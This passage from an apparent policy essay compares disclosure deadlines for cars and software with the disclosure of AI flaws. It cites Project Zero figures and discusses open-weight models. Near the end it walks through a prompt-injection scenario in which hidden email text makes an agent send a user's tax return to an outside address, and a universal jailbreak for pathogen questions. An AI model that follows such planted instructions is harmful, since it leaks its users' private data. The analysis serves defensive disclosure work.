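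McQueen and colleagues also looked at 15 flaws from the widely publicized Pwn2Own hacking contests of 2007 to 2010. Vendors fixed ten of them within 83 days. The other five were still unpatched after more than 310 days, and three of those after more than 676. Publicity without a firm deadline worked well on some companies and not at all on others, as it did with carmakers.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has the longest record of setting companies a short deadline. For more than a decade, its researchers had let companies choose when to publish, and many fixes took over six months or never came. The team now gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, with up to 14 more if a fix is imminent. Of 2,131 flaws, it published 95 without a patch, so companies met the deadline 95.5% of the time (Project Zero, 2019, figures updated to July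 2025). The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018 (Schoen, 2022).

Companies also seem to time their fixes to the deadline. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* (2025) lists 12 fixed flaws in Microsoft's Windows, each of which took between 75 and 103 days to fix, against a limit of 104. Adobe fixed one flaw in 12 days and Samsung fixed another in one day, so the deadline does not explain the fastest fixes.

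These are Google's own figures, and Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, points out that Google benefits when it reduces confidence in competitors' products. Project Zero also acknowledges that some companies have put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline. Even if the figures are accurate, then, a deadline can get one flaw fixed sooner by delaying fixes for others, and each finder would gain less if every finder set a deadline.

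There is less evidence about regulation. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that companies patched faster under legislative pressure. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) found that repair times on a bounty platform were long but fell steadily after the platform launched. Some of that fall may not be real, because such figures include only flaws that have already been fixed, which leaves out recent reports that will take a long time to fix.

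Together, the software studies make it likely that the deadline made Fiat Chrysler act. They should also apply to AI companies, which are more like software makers than like the carmakers of 2010 because they have engineers on hand and can update their products whenever they want. But the studies cover flaws that programmers know how to fix, and it is unclear how much a deadline achieves when nobody knows how to fix the flaw.

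### Whether a company can fix a model

Piao and colleagues describe two views of whether AI flaws differ from ordinary software flaws. On the first view, they do, because programmers write ordinary software and can correct a faulty line, while a model follows probabilistic rules learned from huge amounts of data, and no single line is wrong. On the second view, a failure's effect matters more than its cause. If a stranger can make a system leak private data, the system has a security flaw, whether the attack exploits a database or a language model.

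The second view is more useful for deciding whether a company should act, because a company can often prevent the harm without correcting the model. For example, it can block an agent from sending files to unknown addresses, even if planted text can still make the agent try. This works when the harm depends on something outside the model. When the answer itself is harmful, as with a jailbreak, the company has only training and filters, and neither stops every harmful answer.

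Companies can also neglect flaws that look fairly easy to fix. Piao and colleagues report that Boucher and colleagues got little response when they told several companies that a single invisible character could disrupt their commercial language models. Most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. They could presumably have removed such characters before the text reached the model, so the lack of a discrete fix does not explain every slow response.

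Car repairs are also not always as complete as closing the Jeep's port. In 2011, GM tried to block the Impala attack through Verizon's network, but the block failed about once in every 10 or 12 restarts of the car, according to WIRED. An attacker could have dialed thousands of cars automatically and taken over those that were exposed, much as a person can keep retrying a jailbreak that a filter usually stops. GM eventually made a better repair by rewriting the software in the cars, but an AI company may have nothing better than a partial block.

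This difference makes AI companies likely to respond worse to jailbreaks, because the work has no clear end and they can credibly cite its difficulty as a reason to postpone it. Deadlines can still be useful. Project Zero gave companies 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in computer processors that software updates could only partly address. It had granted exceptions for only 10 of 2,103 flaws, so a finder can allow more time for an unusually hard repair and still keep deadlines in general.

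### Agreeing on the failure and checking the repair

When a stranger disables a car's brakes, an engineer and a driver can agree that something is wrong. Fiat Chrysler disputed whether the Jeep's flaw was a legal defect, but it did not claim that the brakes were supposed to work that way. An AI company can claim that many outputs are roughly what its model is supposed to produce. Some companies do, and "expected behavior" is among their common reasons for rejecting AI reports. Such disagreement makes a poor response more likely. It is worst for subjects such as bias or flattery, where the company and the finder may want different things from the model, and matters much less when an agent leaks a password.

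If a company tells Project Zero that it will not fix a reported flaw, the team treats the flaw as an ordinary bug and publishes the details. Project Zero says companies have judged its reports more carefully since it adopted this rule. The rule would be reckless for dangerous jailbreaks, but it suits those that are merely embarrassing, because a company that says a behavior is not a flaw has little basis for asking the finder to keep quiet about it.

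Repairs are also harder to check in AI models than in cars. After the Jeep recall, NHTSA reviewed the results of outside security tests and concluded that the remedies "appear to have eliminated" the vulnerabilities, according to *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*. An AI company could pass a simple check by blocking the exact prompts in the report. Transluce, the nonprofit AI evaluator, may therefore hold back some of its attack prompts and use them later to test whether the developer has fixed the wider problem. This precaution is sensible, but it gives the developer fewer examples to learn from.

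A company has less reason to fix a flaw thoroughly if it knows nobody can check the repair. Outsiders who still have an account with an AI lab can at least repeat their own attacks, which is easier than obtaining another Jeep to test. But this only shows whether the repair works in the version they tested. The lab can adjust a filter or release a new model the following week, and the repair may no longer hold.

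### Hosted models and released weights

AI companies that host their own models can act faster than carmakers, so they should respond better to any flaw they accept as real and know how to block.

Fiat Chrysler paid for each Jeep's update once, but an AI lab's new filter has drawbacks for as long as it runs. The lab therefore has a continuing reason to loosen the filter, and users might never learn that it had.

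A developer that releases a model's weights loses this advantage. Fiat Chrysler could write to Jeep owners because it could find out who they were. FCA US's last quarterly report on the recall lists only 2,770 of more than 1.4 million vehicles as unreachable. A developer that lets people download a model has no such list of users, and some of them won't want the fix. Drivers have good reason to install a repair because they want working brakes, but someone who wants help with a weapon will keep the old version of the model on purpose.

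An outside finding about an open-weight model is most valuable before release. Afterwards, the developer can do little beyond improving the next version and warning companies that run the model for others. A disclosure deadline is also much less useful then, because the developer cannot recall the model. Transluce allows for this and may withhold dangerous details indefinitely, especially when the flaw is in an open-weight model and nobody could feasibly patch it.

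### Who bears the harm

Carmakers had to worry about angry customers. The people harmed by a jailbreak are often not the AI company's customers, so market pressure is weaker, and AI companies are likely to respond worse than carmakers did unless another source of pressure replaces it.

Volkswagen's diesel exhaust harmed everyone who breathed it, but drivers had little reason to complain, and it took outsiders and a regulator to end the emissions fraud. A frontier AI company has some reasons to protect people who aren't its customers, since a disaster would damage its reputation and invite regulation, and its staff may want to prevent one. Those reasons are strongest for the worst dangers and weak for everyday abuse. Prompt injection is different because its victim is a paying user, who has reason to complain.

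### A prompt injection that leaks a user's data

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to summarize her email. One message, from a stranger, contains hidden instructions to find her tax return and send it to an outside address. A researcher demonstrates this attack on his own accounts and reports it to the company that makes the agent.

He can film the attack safely, and viewers would not doubt that the agent had failed. He can also set a credible deadline and, if the company misses it, publish a description that tells users what to avoid without printing the text. His legal position is fairly good because he has attacked only his own data, though the company's terms may still let it close his account. No US agency could order a recall of the agent, but a privacy regulator might take an interest once other people lost their tax returns.

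The company can release a fix within hours by making the agent ask before it sends a file to a new address. It probably also has somebody to read the report, since most of the policies Piao and colleagues studied that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it. Temizkan and colleagues found that ordinary software makers patched serious threats to confidentiality faster than flaws that make a system stop working. A flaw that leaks a tax return is the kind they patched faster.

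The lab would most likely respond as Subaru did, with a repair in days. The repair could take much longer if a small firm sells the agent and rents the model from another company, since each might wait for the other to act, as carmakers and their suppliers have done. The lab might also not act on the report if the attack works only one time in ten, because OpenAI's bounty requires an attack to work at least half the time. The repair would probably be narrow, as when Kia fixed one website and left a similar weakness in another. The next attacker might have the agent hide the same data in a web address.

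### A universal jailbreak for dangerous biology

Suppose an outside researcher finds a prompt that makes the company's hosted model answer almost any question about dangerous pathogens. The harm would be far greater than from a leaked tax return, but several of the conditions that made carmakers act are weaker here.

Researchers who hack a car can show the public a video of it ending up in a ditch. A researcher who gets dangerous answers from an AI model has no comparable footage. A video of the answers would spread them, and a video with the answers blacked out would prove little, since few viewers could tell whether the model had given real help or confident nonsense.

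A disclosure deadline is also hard to use for a jailbreak. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed software flaw seldom helps attackers much, because an attack usually requires several flaws and turning them into a working attack takes skill. But anyone can paste a published jailbreak into a chat window, though they would still need materials and laboratory skill to do harm. A researcher could announce that the jailbreak exists and keep the prompt secret. This would put some pressure on the company, but it would also tell others that there is something to look for. The nondisclosure agreement in OpenAI's private biology program would rule out even that announcement.

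An AI company may close an outside researcher's account before she has finished testing for a jailbreak, unless it has approved her as a tester. The leading companies have people who want to know about jailbreaks, but if she reports hers to the ordinary security bounty, she may be told, as the Ben-Gurion team was, that jailbreaks are out of scope.

An authority such as the European Commission might step in, but it would first need someone with the expertise to judge the finding, and NHTSA lacked such expertise in 2010.

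If the report reaches the right team at a leading company, the company will probably respond quickly, because it has built its strongest filters for this danger and can update them on its own servers. The Ben-Gurion case is a poor comparison because it mostly concerned lesser crimes. She probably won't get proof that the problem is gone. Even if the company blocks her prompt and most of its variations, somebody may find another variation a month later.

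The same finding could go unread at a company with no channel for outside reports. If the model's weights are already public, even an excellent response would not fix the copies people have already downloaded.
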